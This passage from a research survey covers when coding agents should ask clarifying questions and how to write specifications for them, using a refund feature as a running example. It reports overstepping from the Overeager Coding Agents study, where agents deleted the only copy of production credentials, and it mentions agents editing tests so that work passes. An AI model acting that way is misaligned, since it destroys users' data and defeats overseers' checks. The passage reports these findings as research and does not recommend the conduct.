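The version presented at ICLR 2026, titled *Ambig-SWE*, added two newer models with very different results. With the prompt that most strongly encouraged questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about whether to ask 89% of the time. It asked unnecessarily about 3% of complete issues and failed to ask about 18% of vague ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything under any of the three prompts. To measure how much answers helped it, the researchers had to add a step in which it could produce only questions.

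*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on another vague version of SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 54.8% of issues without asking questions, 61.2% when it could ask, and 70.4% with the complete issue, so questions recovered 41% of the loss. When a separate agent looked for missing information, the success rate rose to 69.4%, recovering 94% of the loss. Much of the loss that a single agent fails to recover on such tasks may therefore occur because it doesn't notice that it should ask.

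Sonnet 4.5 did well with only the vague issues. It could read the existing code, and it may have remembered some of these old public issues from training. On such tasks, questions added between 6 and 15 percentage points, compared with 43 and 34 for new software in *SWE-Clar*. The refund task lies somewhere in between, because the invoicing code contains only some of the answers.

Newer models still don't ask reliably, as Huang and colleagues' runs with missing constraints showed.

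### Why answers don't restore everything

Luna failed 51 of the 100 *SWE-Clar* tasks after asking clarifying questions, and 25 when it had the complete requirements. So roughly half of the failures after questions would probably remain even if the agent asked about everything. The other half come mostly from information that never came up in the conversation.

In *SWE-Clar*, the client had fully stated an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, by the time the agents stopped asking questions. Agents in *ICAE-Bench* uncovered 44% to 74% of the hidden constraints. Agents can infer some of the rest, so the software can meet more requirements than the client states.

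This is partly because the client is instructed to answer focused questions without volunteering unrelated rules. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks which part to discuss first. An agent building refunds would learn of the 30-day limit by asking how old a payment can be, but not by asking for everything the client wants. It would also have to think to ask what happens when someone clicks the button twice. More questions don't guarantee better software. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 16 to 24, GLM-5.1 uncovered more constraints but passed slightly fewer tests.

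Misunderstood answers are a smaller problem. Li and colleagues tested agents on requirements that the client had fully explained. Depending on the model, agents got 2.8% to 6.4% of these wrong and gave incomplete answers about another 2.4% to 14.9%.

An agent can also explain a requirement correctly and then implement it incorrectly, which happened with 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements. In one task, Luna explained that badly formed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should return empty results. But its code first converted its input into a list, which turned one kind of invalid input into an empty list. The program then returned empty results instead of reporting an error.

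These building errors account for a larger share of failures in strong models. Of the requirements that GPT-6 Astra's software failed, the agent had correctly explained about 68% in the run that answered questions. For Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, the figure was about 34%. Better questions would probably help the weaker models more, while Astra would benefit more from checking its code against the requirements it can already explain. This comparison assumes that the agent had the same understanding in that run as in the one that wrote the code. The two runs started from the same conversation but continued separately, so the match isn't exact.

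The harness also matters. When Peng and colleagues moved GPT-5.5 from Claude Code to another harness, OpenHands, the model uncovered slightly more of the hidden constraints (76.8%, up from 73.2%) but passed fewer tests (31.5%, down from 53.3%). In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in sessions where a simulated user reveals requirements gradually and criticises the work. The strongest models recovered most of what the user wanted but still introduced bugs and forgot requirements as feedback accumulated.

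### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* is in some ways ideal. It has the complete requirements, is always available, and doesn't change its mind. A supervisor also checks its draft replies. Of 4,418 drafts, the supervisor sent back 561. About 300 of those contained errors, and review corrected some 260 of them. A human client who misremembers the refund policy has no such check, so the agent would build on the wrong answer.

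The original clients may not have known all the answers at the start. In the Upwork conversations where further requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came later, perhaps because nobody had asked or because the client hadn't decided yet. In either case, the simulated client could answer questions about them on the first day.

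*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), a position paper, raises the same concern about simulators in general. Real users often leave expectations unspoken and change their minds partway through a task, while models instructed to act like a human tend to be cooperative and similar to one another. Two studies outside programming compared simulated users with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested 451 people and 31 simulators on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The simulators made the tasks easier and inflated the agents' success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real ones.

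The evidence from coding sessions is more mixed. For *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators looked at 156 pairs of sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulated user that seems real can still react wrongly. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded coding sessions with new agents and looked for simulated replies that didn't fit the original user. The *SWE-Together* simulator works from a script of the user's recorded messages. When the new agent did something the script didn't cover, the simulator tended to accept it or tell the agent to carry on, and 96% of its replays contained at least one such reply. A simulator given only the user's goals asked for something before the real user had in 77.5% of its replays.

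Kim and colleagues also compared the simulators' individual replies with what the real user had written at the same point. Their own simulator came closest, but its similarity score averaged only 53 out of 100.

Standard quality checks may not catch these faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent, and then applied four published sets of checks. Three sets detected five or six of the ten faults, and the fourth detected none. Some of the combined scores rose when the simulated user was told to accept broken work.

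*SWE-Clar* and *ICAE-Bench* avoid some of these problems. Their simulated users only answer questions, never judge the finished software, and are limited in how much each reply can give away. The choice of model for the simulated user still matters. Peng and colleagues kept the coding agent and the prepared answers the same and changed only the model that matched questions to answers. GLM-5.1's score ranged from 27.4% to 40.7%, with the lowest score coming from runs with the simulated user that disclosed the most constraints. These runs covered only 50 projects, so some of the spread may be chance, but 13 points is large compared with the gaps between many of the agents in these studies.

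It is unclear whether real users would help an agent more or less than simulated ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one, which would overstate the value of questions. But a real manager asked "How old can a payment be?" might also mention the approval rule, whereas the client in *SWE-Clar* has instructions not to bring up unrelated rules. The results apply best to someone who has already settled the requirements and will answer every question. A company with a written refund policy is close to that. If nobody there has decided what should happen on day 31, the agent's question may start a week-long discussion.

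## When an agent should ask, what it should ask and when it should stop

Clarifying questions recovered at least half of the loss in most of the experiments in the previous section, but they help only with gaps that the agent notices. Many agents rarely ask unless told to, and an agent told to ask can waste the user's time with questions it could answer by reading the code. It is more dependable to make questions a fixed stage of the work, with rules for what to ask and when to stop.

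### The question loop

For the refund job, that stage could go like this:

1. The agent inspects the application without changing it. It finds the invoice records, a rounding function, a manager role and the public interface.
2. It lists the decisions it would have to make in order to build refunds, with at least two plausible answers to each.
3. It drops the decisions that the repository or the request already settles. The rounding function, for instance, settles how many decimal places yen have.
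4. It drops the decisions that wouldn't change what the software does, such as the name of an internal variable.
5. It asks the user about the rest, including who may approve a refund and how old a payment can be.
6. It writes the answers to a file, so that they outlast the session.
7. It goes through the remaining list again, because an answer can settle another question or raise a new one. When nothing left is worth a question, it stops asking and builds.

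Some evidence suggests that agents should inspect before they ask. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database queries. Each gap was a missing value, an ambiguous instruction or a contradiction that the agent could not resolve by looking up or guessing the answer. A simulated colleague gave the answer only if the agent's question targeted the gap, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the request. The researchers chose gaps that come to light during the work, so the difference will be smaller for gaps that are visible in the request. Still, a user who demands all the questions before the agent has opened a file will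 probably miss some important ones.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the listing and filtering of clarifying questions for short programming problems. It proposes questions over several rounds, then drops any that don't concern required behaviour or that the request already answers. The model must cite the text that answers a question before dropping it as already answered. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers, writes three programs for each, and runs all six on the same seven or more inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs give different results on at least one input. A result counts only when two of the three programs in a group agree on it, so one buggy program can't make a pointless question look important.

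In the refund job, "Is the limit 30 or 60 days?" would pass this test because an invoice paid 45 days ago separates the two groups, but "Should the limit be in a constant or a settings file?" would fail it.

On average across four models, 45% of the method's questions matched one on the benchmark's list of needed questions, and it asked 38% of the needed ones. Prompting the same models to ask when necessary gave 42% and 19%. Even the better method missed most of the needed questions, although it could ask up to five per task.

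Removing either of the filters that need less computation lowered the share of needed questions more than removing the six-program test did. With GPT-5-mini, 36% of the method's questions matched a needed one. That fell to 26% without the check for questions that the request already answers, and to 21% without the step that reconsiders the list after each answer and decides whether to stop. Without the six-program test, it fell to 28%, and the method found slightly more of the needed questions. A user who doesn't want to run six programs per question can still tell the agent to check whether the request already answers a question before asking it, and to review its list after every reply.

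The wording of a question matters too. *ClarEval* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks for code to "organize" a list of items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and how to handle an ID before asking about the order. CodeLlama-70B sorted by ID in ascending order without asking. *ClarEval* (2026) counts only CodeLlama-70B's response as a failure, but the user had to reply two extra times to Qwen2.5-Coder.

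### How harnesses put questions into the loop

Many harnesses have a question tool, which pauses the loop and shows the user a question, often with several answers to choose from. Claude Code's is called AskUserQuestion. Some also have a planning mode. In Claude Code's version, the agent reads files and answers questions but makes no changes until the user approves a plan or leaves the mode. Anthropic advises users to skip the plan when they could describe the whole change in one sentence.

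Agents that have a tool for asking questions don't always use it. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses and found that agents rarely used the built-in question tools, partly because some harnesses discourage questions once building has begun. The researchers then added detailed instructions on when and how to ask, and their own question tool. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs rose from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7.

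The two harnesses also responded to different instructions. Codex asked far more questions when told that it *must* ask, while Claude Code improved more when forbidden to infer answers from the code. The second rule contradicts the advice to drop questions that the agent can answer from the repository. It helps on HiL-Bench because every task there lacks information that isn't in the code, but in an ordinary repository it would lead the agent to ask questions it could answer by reading another file.

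Ji and colleagues also found that the harness had a large effect on how often the model asked questions. In their operations tasks, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier, but they didn't test this.

Newer models are much better at knowing when to ask. In the original HiL-Bench experiments, four models solved 64% to 88% of the software tasks with complete information, but only 2% to 12% when they had to ask for what was missing. Those low rates exaggerate how badly the models asked, because a model fails a task if it misses even one gap. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder at 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Opus 4.6. The scores are unlabeled but consistent with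 a pass rate over the 300 tasks. Some of the improvement could come from training on the 200 public tasks. Elfeki and colleagues had already shown that models can be trained to ask better questions. When they rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for well-aimed questions on database tasks, it also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

### A separate agent that looks for gaps

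A tool maker can also use a separate model to detect gaps. *Curiosity by Design* (2025), an early version of this approach, uses a classifier to flag unclear requests and a second model to write the question before the agent writes any code. Because the classifier checks only the request, it can't catch gaps that appear only in the code.

*Ask or Assume?* uses a main agent to explore the repository and edit the code, and an "intent agent" to follow the history of the run and look for missing information. This two-agent design, mentioned in the previous section, solved 69.4% of vague issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

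The timing of the questions may explain part of the difference. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the run, after it had probably committed to an approach. The pair asked 42% early and 43% in the middle.

The pair asked questions on 344 of 500 issues (68.8%), about three each time. It solved 227 of those issues, while an agent that couldn't ask solved 153, so the answers probably weren't needed on roughly 44% of them. On the 156 issues where the pair didn't ask, it solved 120 and the agent that couldn't ask solved 121, so the pair lost almost nothing by not asking. Another model, Kimi K2.6, asked on 87% of issues, with almost nine questions each time, and reached the same overall success rate.

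Fang and colleagues ran the same method on their own benchmark and found that only 33% of the questions it asked matched a needed question, and that it asked 24% of the needed questions. The benchmark's tasks are short problems with little to explore, so an agent that watches the run has less information to use. The figures may therefore not apply to large repositories.

### Which questions are worth the user's time

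A question about a real gap is still useless if the user can't answer it or the answer doesn't help. *Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), uses bug reports to study both problems. The researchers took the 700 rewritten reports described earlier and fitted models that use the kinds of information in a report to predict whether the agent will fix the bug. They then calculated a Shapley value for each kind, which is the change in the prediction when that kind is added, averaged over every order in which the kinds could be added.

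They used the results to train CLARITI, a small model that writes clarifying questions. The table compares the influence of each kind of information, as a share of the total, with the questions that GPT-5 and CLARITI asked:

| Kind of information | Influence on success | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and other details of the failure | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
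| Implementation details | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and environment | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The estimates overlap too much for a firm ranking. The paper also argues that people most often leave out the less valuable information, but its text and table differ on whether expected behaviour or error information is missing from 65% of unclear reports. The ranking also covers only repairs. A request for a new feature, such as "Add refunds", has no error message, and the agent mostly needs to know the expected behaviour.

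The findings about answerable questions should transfer better. GPT-5 and a smaller model wrote questions about 500 shortened reports, and a question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could copy, look up or observe, such as an error's stack trace or the Python version. Unanswerable ones were more often about the program's internals or required a judgement, such as which version would be "optimal". The proportion of answerable questions fell and success levelled off as the number of questions rose. For the refund job, this suggests asking the manager "What should happen if someone clicks the button twice?" rather than "How should the payment service handle concurrent requests?"

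CLARITI's training rewarded specific questions about influential information that the user could provide and the report didn't already contain. On 250 vague reports, the coding agent solved 22.4% without questions, 35.6% after GPT-5's questions, 36.8% after CLARITI's, and 41.6% with the full report. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 amounts to three reports and could easily be chance. It more clearly saved the user time, asking 3.0 questions on average compared with GPT-5's 5.1. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. Even with that reward, CLARITI's average answerability score was only 0.37.

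### Deciding whether to ask

An answerable question about a real gap can still cost more than it saves. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, define the value of a question as a difference:

$$g(h,z) = Q(h,z) - V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far and $z$ is the information the agent might request. $Q$ is the expected result if it asks, and $V$ is the expected result if it continues without that question. The agent asks only when $Q$ is greater than $V$.

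This is different from asking whatever would reveal the most about the user. Suppose an assistant must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about the latest acceptable arrival time can affect the choice, while asking about preferred airlines can't, even though it may reveal a lot about the user.

To estimate the difference, the researchers ran the task several times with the question and several times without it, always from the same point in a conversation. They then trained a small controller to predict the result. With a four-billion-parameter model, the method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning, for example, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. In all six settings where they compared the two, training guided by the value of a question worked better than training guided by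 how much information it revealed. None of the tests involved programming and all the users were simulated, so the study is better evidence for the principle than for any gain in coding agents.

A developer can apply the same principle with rough estimates. If $p$ is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, $R$ is the cost of the rework when it is, and $c$ is the cost of the interruption, the agent should ask when

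$$p \times R > c$$

A question that avoids a 10% chance of two hours' rework saves 12 minutes on average, so it is worth asking if it takes the user less time than that. This assumes that the user knows the answer. If there is only an even chance of that, the average saving falls to six minutes.

Here is the rule applied to refunds, with invented but plausible estimates. Suppose any interruption takes 10 minutes of the user's concentration, plus one minute for each question.

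| Open decision | Chance of a wrong guess | Rework | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a manager have to approve refunds? | 50% | 4 hours | 120 minutes |
| How old can a payment be? | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Should the log include refused attempts? | 40% | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Is the existing rounding function the right one? | 2% | 30 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| What should the button say? | 50% | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes |

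The approval question easily justifies an 11-minute interruption. The questions about the age limit and the log don't justify one on their own. But once the agent is interrupting the user about approval, each extra question adds only one minute, so both are worth asking. The agent should make the remaining two decisions itself.

The estimate for the age limit is also too low, because it assumes that somebody notices the mistake in time. Changing 60 to 30 takes a few minutes, but a reviewer can easily miss the wrong number. If there is a 20% chance that nobody notices, and the resulting refunds cost the company the equivalent of ten hours' work, the expected loss rises from 9 minutes to about 115. When a mistake would be quick to fix but hard to notice, an agent has more reason to ask than the repair time suggests.

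An agent can estimate the chance that its guess is wrong, though often badly, but it usually can't know how much a mistake would harm the company. *Clarification Budgets* (2026) argues that this harm depends on the product and should be set out in a policy outside the model rather than left to the model's judgement. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) applies an expected-value rule to the inputs of an agent's tools, where the possible values are easier to list. For a coding project, it may be enough to give the agent standing instructions to ask about permissions, money and deleted data, and to decide labels and layout without asking.

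### Actions that nobody can undo

The rule treats a wrong guess as work that someone can redo, which doesn't hold for a deleted database or an email to 400 customers. Replacing the rework time with a very large number makes the decision depend on very small probabilities. If cleaning up after the emails takes 100 hours, a 1% chance of sending them by mistake justifies an hour of the user's time, and a 0.1% chance justifies six minutes. No agent can reliably tell those two chances apart, so a fixed requirement to get confirmation is safer than a calculation for irreversible actions.

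Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends instructing the agent to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change in the scope of the work, or input that only the user can provide. When it reaches one of these points, the agent should ask its question and end the turn.

The instruction has to mention such actions explicitly, because agents don't reliably become more careful when a mistake could do more damage. In Ji and colleagues' operations tasks, the possible damage had little effect on whether agents asked. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 42% of runs in contained settings and 47% in shared or production ones. It asked much more often when the target was vague, perhaps because a vague target suggests an obvious question, such as "Which of these three branches?", and danger alone doesn't.

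The model also may not follow an instruction. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points. A hook can block a command whatever the model decides. For requirement 8, the company could go further and give the agent a test environment whose mail server can't reach real customers, so that the agent has no need to ask. This also reduces the number of confirmations, which become less useful with repetition because, as Anthropic puts it, users are just clicking through after the tenth approval.

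### Having the agent interview the user

For a larger feature, the user can hand the whole question stage to the agent. Anthropic and several developers describe much the same procedure:

1. The user writes a short description, which can be a single sentence.
2. The user tells the agent to conduct an interview with its question tool, covering the technical approach, the user interface, unusual cases and trade-offs. A version of the prompt that rickhigh reproduces also rules out obvious questions.
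3. The agent asks until it has covered everything, then writes the result to a file as a specification.
4. The user starts a new session and tells the agent to build from the file.

VelvetShark's *Stop prompting Claude Code let it interview you* starts from one sentence about a command-line tool for saving and searching bookmarks. It reports that such interviews run to 10, 20 or sometimes more than 40 questions. The new session keeps the interview from influencing the build, except through what the file contains. The user should therefore read the file before that session starts and correct anything the agent misunderstood. (The next section covers what belongs in it.)

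The procedure partly fits the evidence, since it puts the questions before the code and saves the answers. But the accounts of it come from people who like it, and none compares it with another method. The prompts don't tell the agent to read the existing code first, which matters a great deal for the invoicing application, though little for a new bookmark tool. They also have no real stopping rule, since an agent can always find another trade-off to discuss. *How Claude Code's Interview Mode Changed My Workflow* also mentions more than 40 questions for big features. At a minute each, answering them would take over 40 minutes, which is reasonable before two weeks of work but too long before an afternoon's. It would help to tell the agent to start with the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and to stop when the next answer wouldn't change what it builds.

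### The case against asking

A question blocks an unattended run. If an agent starts at seven in the evening and stops ten minutes later to ask about the refund limit, the feature will still be unfinished when the user returns in the morning. For such runs, Anthropic recommends nearly the opposite of an interview: the agent should know that nobody is watching, continue without asking when an action is reversible and follows from the request, and stop only when it has finished or needs input that only the user can supply.

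The usual compromise is to state assumptions and proceed. The agent picks 60 days and lists the number as an assumption at the top of its final message. A reviewer is then much less likely to mistake a made-up number for a deliberate choice. A user can also check the assumptions before any code exists. The tool described in freeCodeCamp's *How to Stop Letting AI Agents Guess Your Requirements* turns a vague request into a specification, a plan and a list of tasks so that the user can catch wrong assumptions early. Either way, someone has to read the assumptions. Stating an assumption and proceeding works badly for a decision like manager approval, because hours of later work may depend on it. An agent that will run overnight should ask about such a decision before the user leaves.

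Users also get tired of questions, and agents already ask them fairly often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a summary of Anthropic's research by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports that 35% of Claude Code's stops offer a choice between approaches, while only 13% clarify a vague request. The agent could probably make some of those choices itself.

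Asking questions in one batch reduces the burden on the user, as the refund calculation shows, but the agent has to inspect the code first. Some gaps will still appear only during the work. The agent can save the minor ones for its final message and interrupt again only for a decision that would be hard to reverse.

Users often don't know what they want until they see a result. A support manager may have no opinion on whether staff should enter a refund as an amount or a percentage, and may give an arbitrary answer to get past the question. The agent will then treat that answer as a firm requirement. Here a throwaway prototype is better than another question. The agent builds a rough refund screen in a separate copy of the application, and two or three support staff try it on invented invoices. The team then writes down what they decide and deletes the code.

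This takes much less work with an agent than it used to, and Anthropic encourages users to try something risky and rewind if it fails. But Claude Code's rewind undoes only the changes that the agent made with its file-editing tools. It won't reverse a command that altered a database or sent an email, so even a throwaway refund screen needs its own test data and a mail server that can't reach customers.

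## Writing a specification an agent can build from and be checked against

Answers from an interview or a prototype help only if they reach the session that builds the feature. A written specification carries them there and later gives the user something to check the finished software against.

### What belongs in the document

Anthropic recommends a specification that an agent can use without any other document. It should list the relevant files and interfaces, rule out work that doesn't belong to the task, and finish with a check that proves the whole feature works. The omissions that did the most damage in earlier experiments suggest a few additions, which makes seven parts:

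- **Purpose:** who needs the feature and why. The agent can fall back on this for small choices that no rule covers.
- **Required behaviour, with examples:** what the software must do, with actual numbers for cases near a limit.
- **Files and interfaces:** the exact names that other programs, or the tests, will use.
- **What must not change:** existing behaviour that someone depends on.
- **Permitted actions:** what the agent may edit and run, and what needs approval first.
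- **Out of scope:** related work that the agent should leave alone.
- **Final check:** a command that passes only if the feature works.

The lines on permitted actions and scope can greatly reduce how often an agent exceeds its authority. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt listed what the user had authorised. The agent exceeded its authority in 17.1% of runs without the list and in none with it. In one tidying task, the folder held some junk files and the only copy of a set of production credentials, and three of the four agents tested deleted the credentials too. A list of what the agent may touch is safer than a list of prohibitions, because it also protects files that the user forgot about.

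A developer interviewed for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) said their team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Some of the specifications in the study also mark undecided points as needing clarification, so that the agent doesn't decide them without saying so.

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, suggests testing a specification for ambiguity by giving it to two models separately and checking whether the resulting programs behave the same way. Monperrus also advises describing what the software does rather than how, so a sentence that names a library or a data structure is probably too detailed. That is a good default, but a name that other programs rely on is part of the required behaviour.

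### A one-page specification for refunds

The middle column of this table is a complete specification for the refund feature, with invented file names. The right column shows what could happen if the agent received only the original request, "Add refunds".

| Part | Specification | What "Add refunds" could produce instead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support staff can return all or part of a customer's payment to the card or account it came from. | A button marks the invoice as refunded but moves no money. |
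| Behaviour 1 | Refunds on an invoice must never add up to more than the customer paid. Example: after refunds of $60 and $30 on a $100 payment, $10.01 fails and $10.00 succeeds. | The code ignores earlier refunds, so staff can refund $60 twice. |
| Behaviour 2 | Amounts must be whole numbers of the currency's smallest unit. Example: ¥1,000 in three parts is ¥333, ¥333 and ¥334. | A customer gets ¥333.33, or three refunds leave ¥1 behind. |
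| Behaviour 3 | The application must refuse a request made more than 30 days after payment. Example: for a payment at noon on 1 June, the deadline is noon on 1 July. | The limit is 60 days, or it runs from the invoice date. |
| Behaviour 4 | Support staff may request a refund, and only a manager may approve it. Needs clarification: may managers approve their own requests? Ask before building this part. | Anyone who can open an invoice can pay out money. |
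| Behaviour 5 | The log must record every refund and every refused attempt, with the person, time and amount. Nobody may edit or delete an entry. | The log omits refused attempts, which a fraud investigation would need. |
| Behaviour 6 | Requests with the same `request_id` must pay only once. Example: two clicks on "Refund" produce one payment. | Two clicks produce two payments. |
| Files and interfaces | Put the logic in `billing/refunds.py`. Use `round_money` from `billing/money.py`. Other programs request a refund at `/invoices/{id}/refunds` with the fields `amount_minor` and `request_id`. | A second rounding function disagrees with the existing one, or the acceptance tests call names that don't exist. |
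| Must not change | Existing public addresses keep their fields and types. The tests in `tests/public_api` and `tests/acceptance` must pass unedited. | Another company's program breaks, or the agent edits the test that would have revealed the problem. |
| Permitted actions | Edit `billing/` and `api/`, and add tests to `tests/unit`. Run the application only with the fake payment provider and fake mail server. Ask before changing an existing database table. | Real customers receive emails about test refunds. |
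| Out of scope | Refunds that customers start themselves, refunds of several invoices at once, and changes to tax reports. | Somebody has to review and maintain features that nobody wanted. |
| Final check | `make check-refunds` runs every example above and the public interface tests. The work is finished when it passes. | The agent rereads its own code, finds no fault and stops. |

The specification has fewer than 300 words. The examples take up a good part of that, but they settle details that the rules leave open. The one for the time limit, for instance, shows that the deadline falls exactly 30 days after the payment rather than at the end of the thirtieth day. Each example can also become an acceptance test. (The next section covers whether to hand the agent the whole document at once.)

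### Plans, specifications and standing instructions

Not every change needs a specification, and some need a different kind of document:

| What the user provides or approves | What it contains | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sentence request | The change itself | The user could describe the finished change in one sentence, such as a new label on a button. |
| A plan for one session | The files the agent intends to change, and how | The approach is uncertain, the change affects several files, or the user doesn't know the code. |
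| A specification kept in the repository | Required behaviour, limits and the final check | Several sessions or people will work from it, or a mistake would be expensive. |
| A standing instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Rules for every task, such as how to run the tests | The agent needs a rule in most sessions and can't learn it from the code. |

The agent writes a session plan itself, usually in plan mode, after exploring the code. A user who reads the plan can correct a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or clicked through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One person, who would read at most a page, reported that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

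Felder and colleagues then built a planning tool that sets out the agent's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria and lets the user comment on each. They had 16 developers compare it with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With the new tool, more of the developers' corrections concerned the software's behaviour and how to verify it. The developers also felt more in control and spent longer on the review.

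Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out. *From Plan to Action* (2026) analysed 21,120 agent runs and found that plans matter for success but that agents often fail to follow them. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that a poor plan can be worse than none. A plan can also look sound but lack a fact it needs, such as the 30-day refund limit. Felder and colleagues interviewed someone who received a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented only in another team's wiki.

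### Whether standing instruction files help

Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and Codex reads AGENTS.md. In two controlled evaluations, such files did not clearly improve task success.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks. The new tasks came from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents attempted every task without an instruction file and with one that an agent had generated. They also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file.

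Generated files lowered average success by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds of file raised the cost per task, partly because the agents explored and tested more. The increase was 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks with generated files, and up to 19% with developers' files.

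The agents generally followed the instructions. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. Descriptions of how the project is organised didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner, though tool makers often recommend including them.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, drawn from three projects. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study is too small to be conclusive, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. But in runs that nearly succeeded, Khatri found design and coding mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

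One line in the file for a compiler project, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished 23% sooner. These figures come from only five tasks.

Both evaluations scored the agents by testing whether their code worked. Such tests usually can't detect whether the code follows a team's conventions, which is much of what these files are for. A team that wants everyone to use `uv` would have got that from the file, even though the success rate stayed the same.

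Anthropic advises users to check each line of the file and remove it if the agent wouldn't make mistakes without it. In the invoicing application, the rule about the fake mail server should stay because it applies to every task. The 30-day limit belongs in the refund specification, and a description of the project's folders is unnecessary.

### What projects do with their specifications

In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. They often use a tool that supplies templates and a sequence of steps, such as GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro or OpenSpec.

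In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared the advice on spec-driven development with what developers do. They interviewed 21 practitioners (eight of whom make spec-driven development tools), analysed Reddit discussions, and examined the specifications in 266 active open-source projects.

Most of the tool makers want specifications to describe only what to build, but an estimated 77.6% of the specifications also describe how to build it. Three-quarters of those name things such as classes, functions or library versions. Users often added such detail deliberately, when they expected the agent to do badly or when it needed to know about an internal interface. But these names can go out of date when somebody reorganises the code, even if the software's behaviour doesn't change.

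People mostly wrote specifications for new features and skipped them for bugs and small changes. They seem to have rarely revised these specifications, since 81.5% of the files have only one recorded commit. That figure overstates how many were never revised, because OpenSpec dominates the sample and archives a separate record of every finished change. The count also leaves out any commits made before a file was moved.

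Most interviewees found that specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit compared the method with direct prompting and reported that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, but couldn't prove that the code was any better. The study describes practice and opinions and doesn't measure code quality.

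Claudino and colleagues do measure code quality, though mainly to evaluate EPIC, their list of 40 practices for writing specifications. They derived it in five steps:

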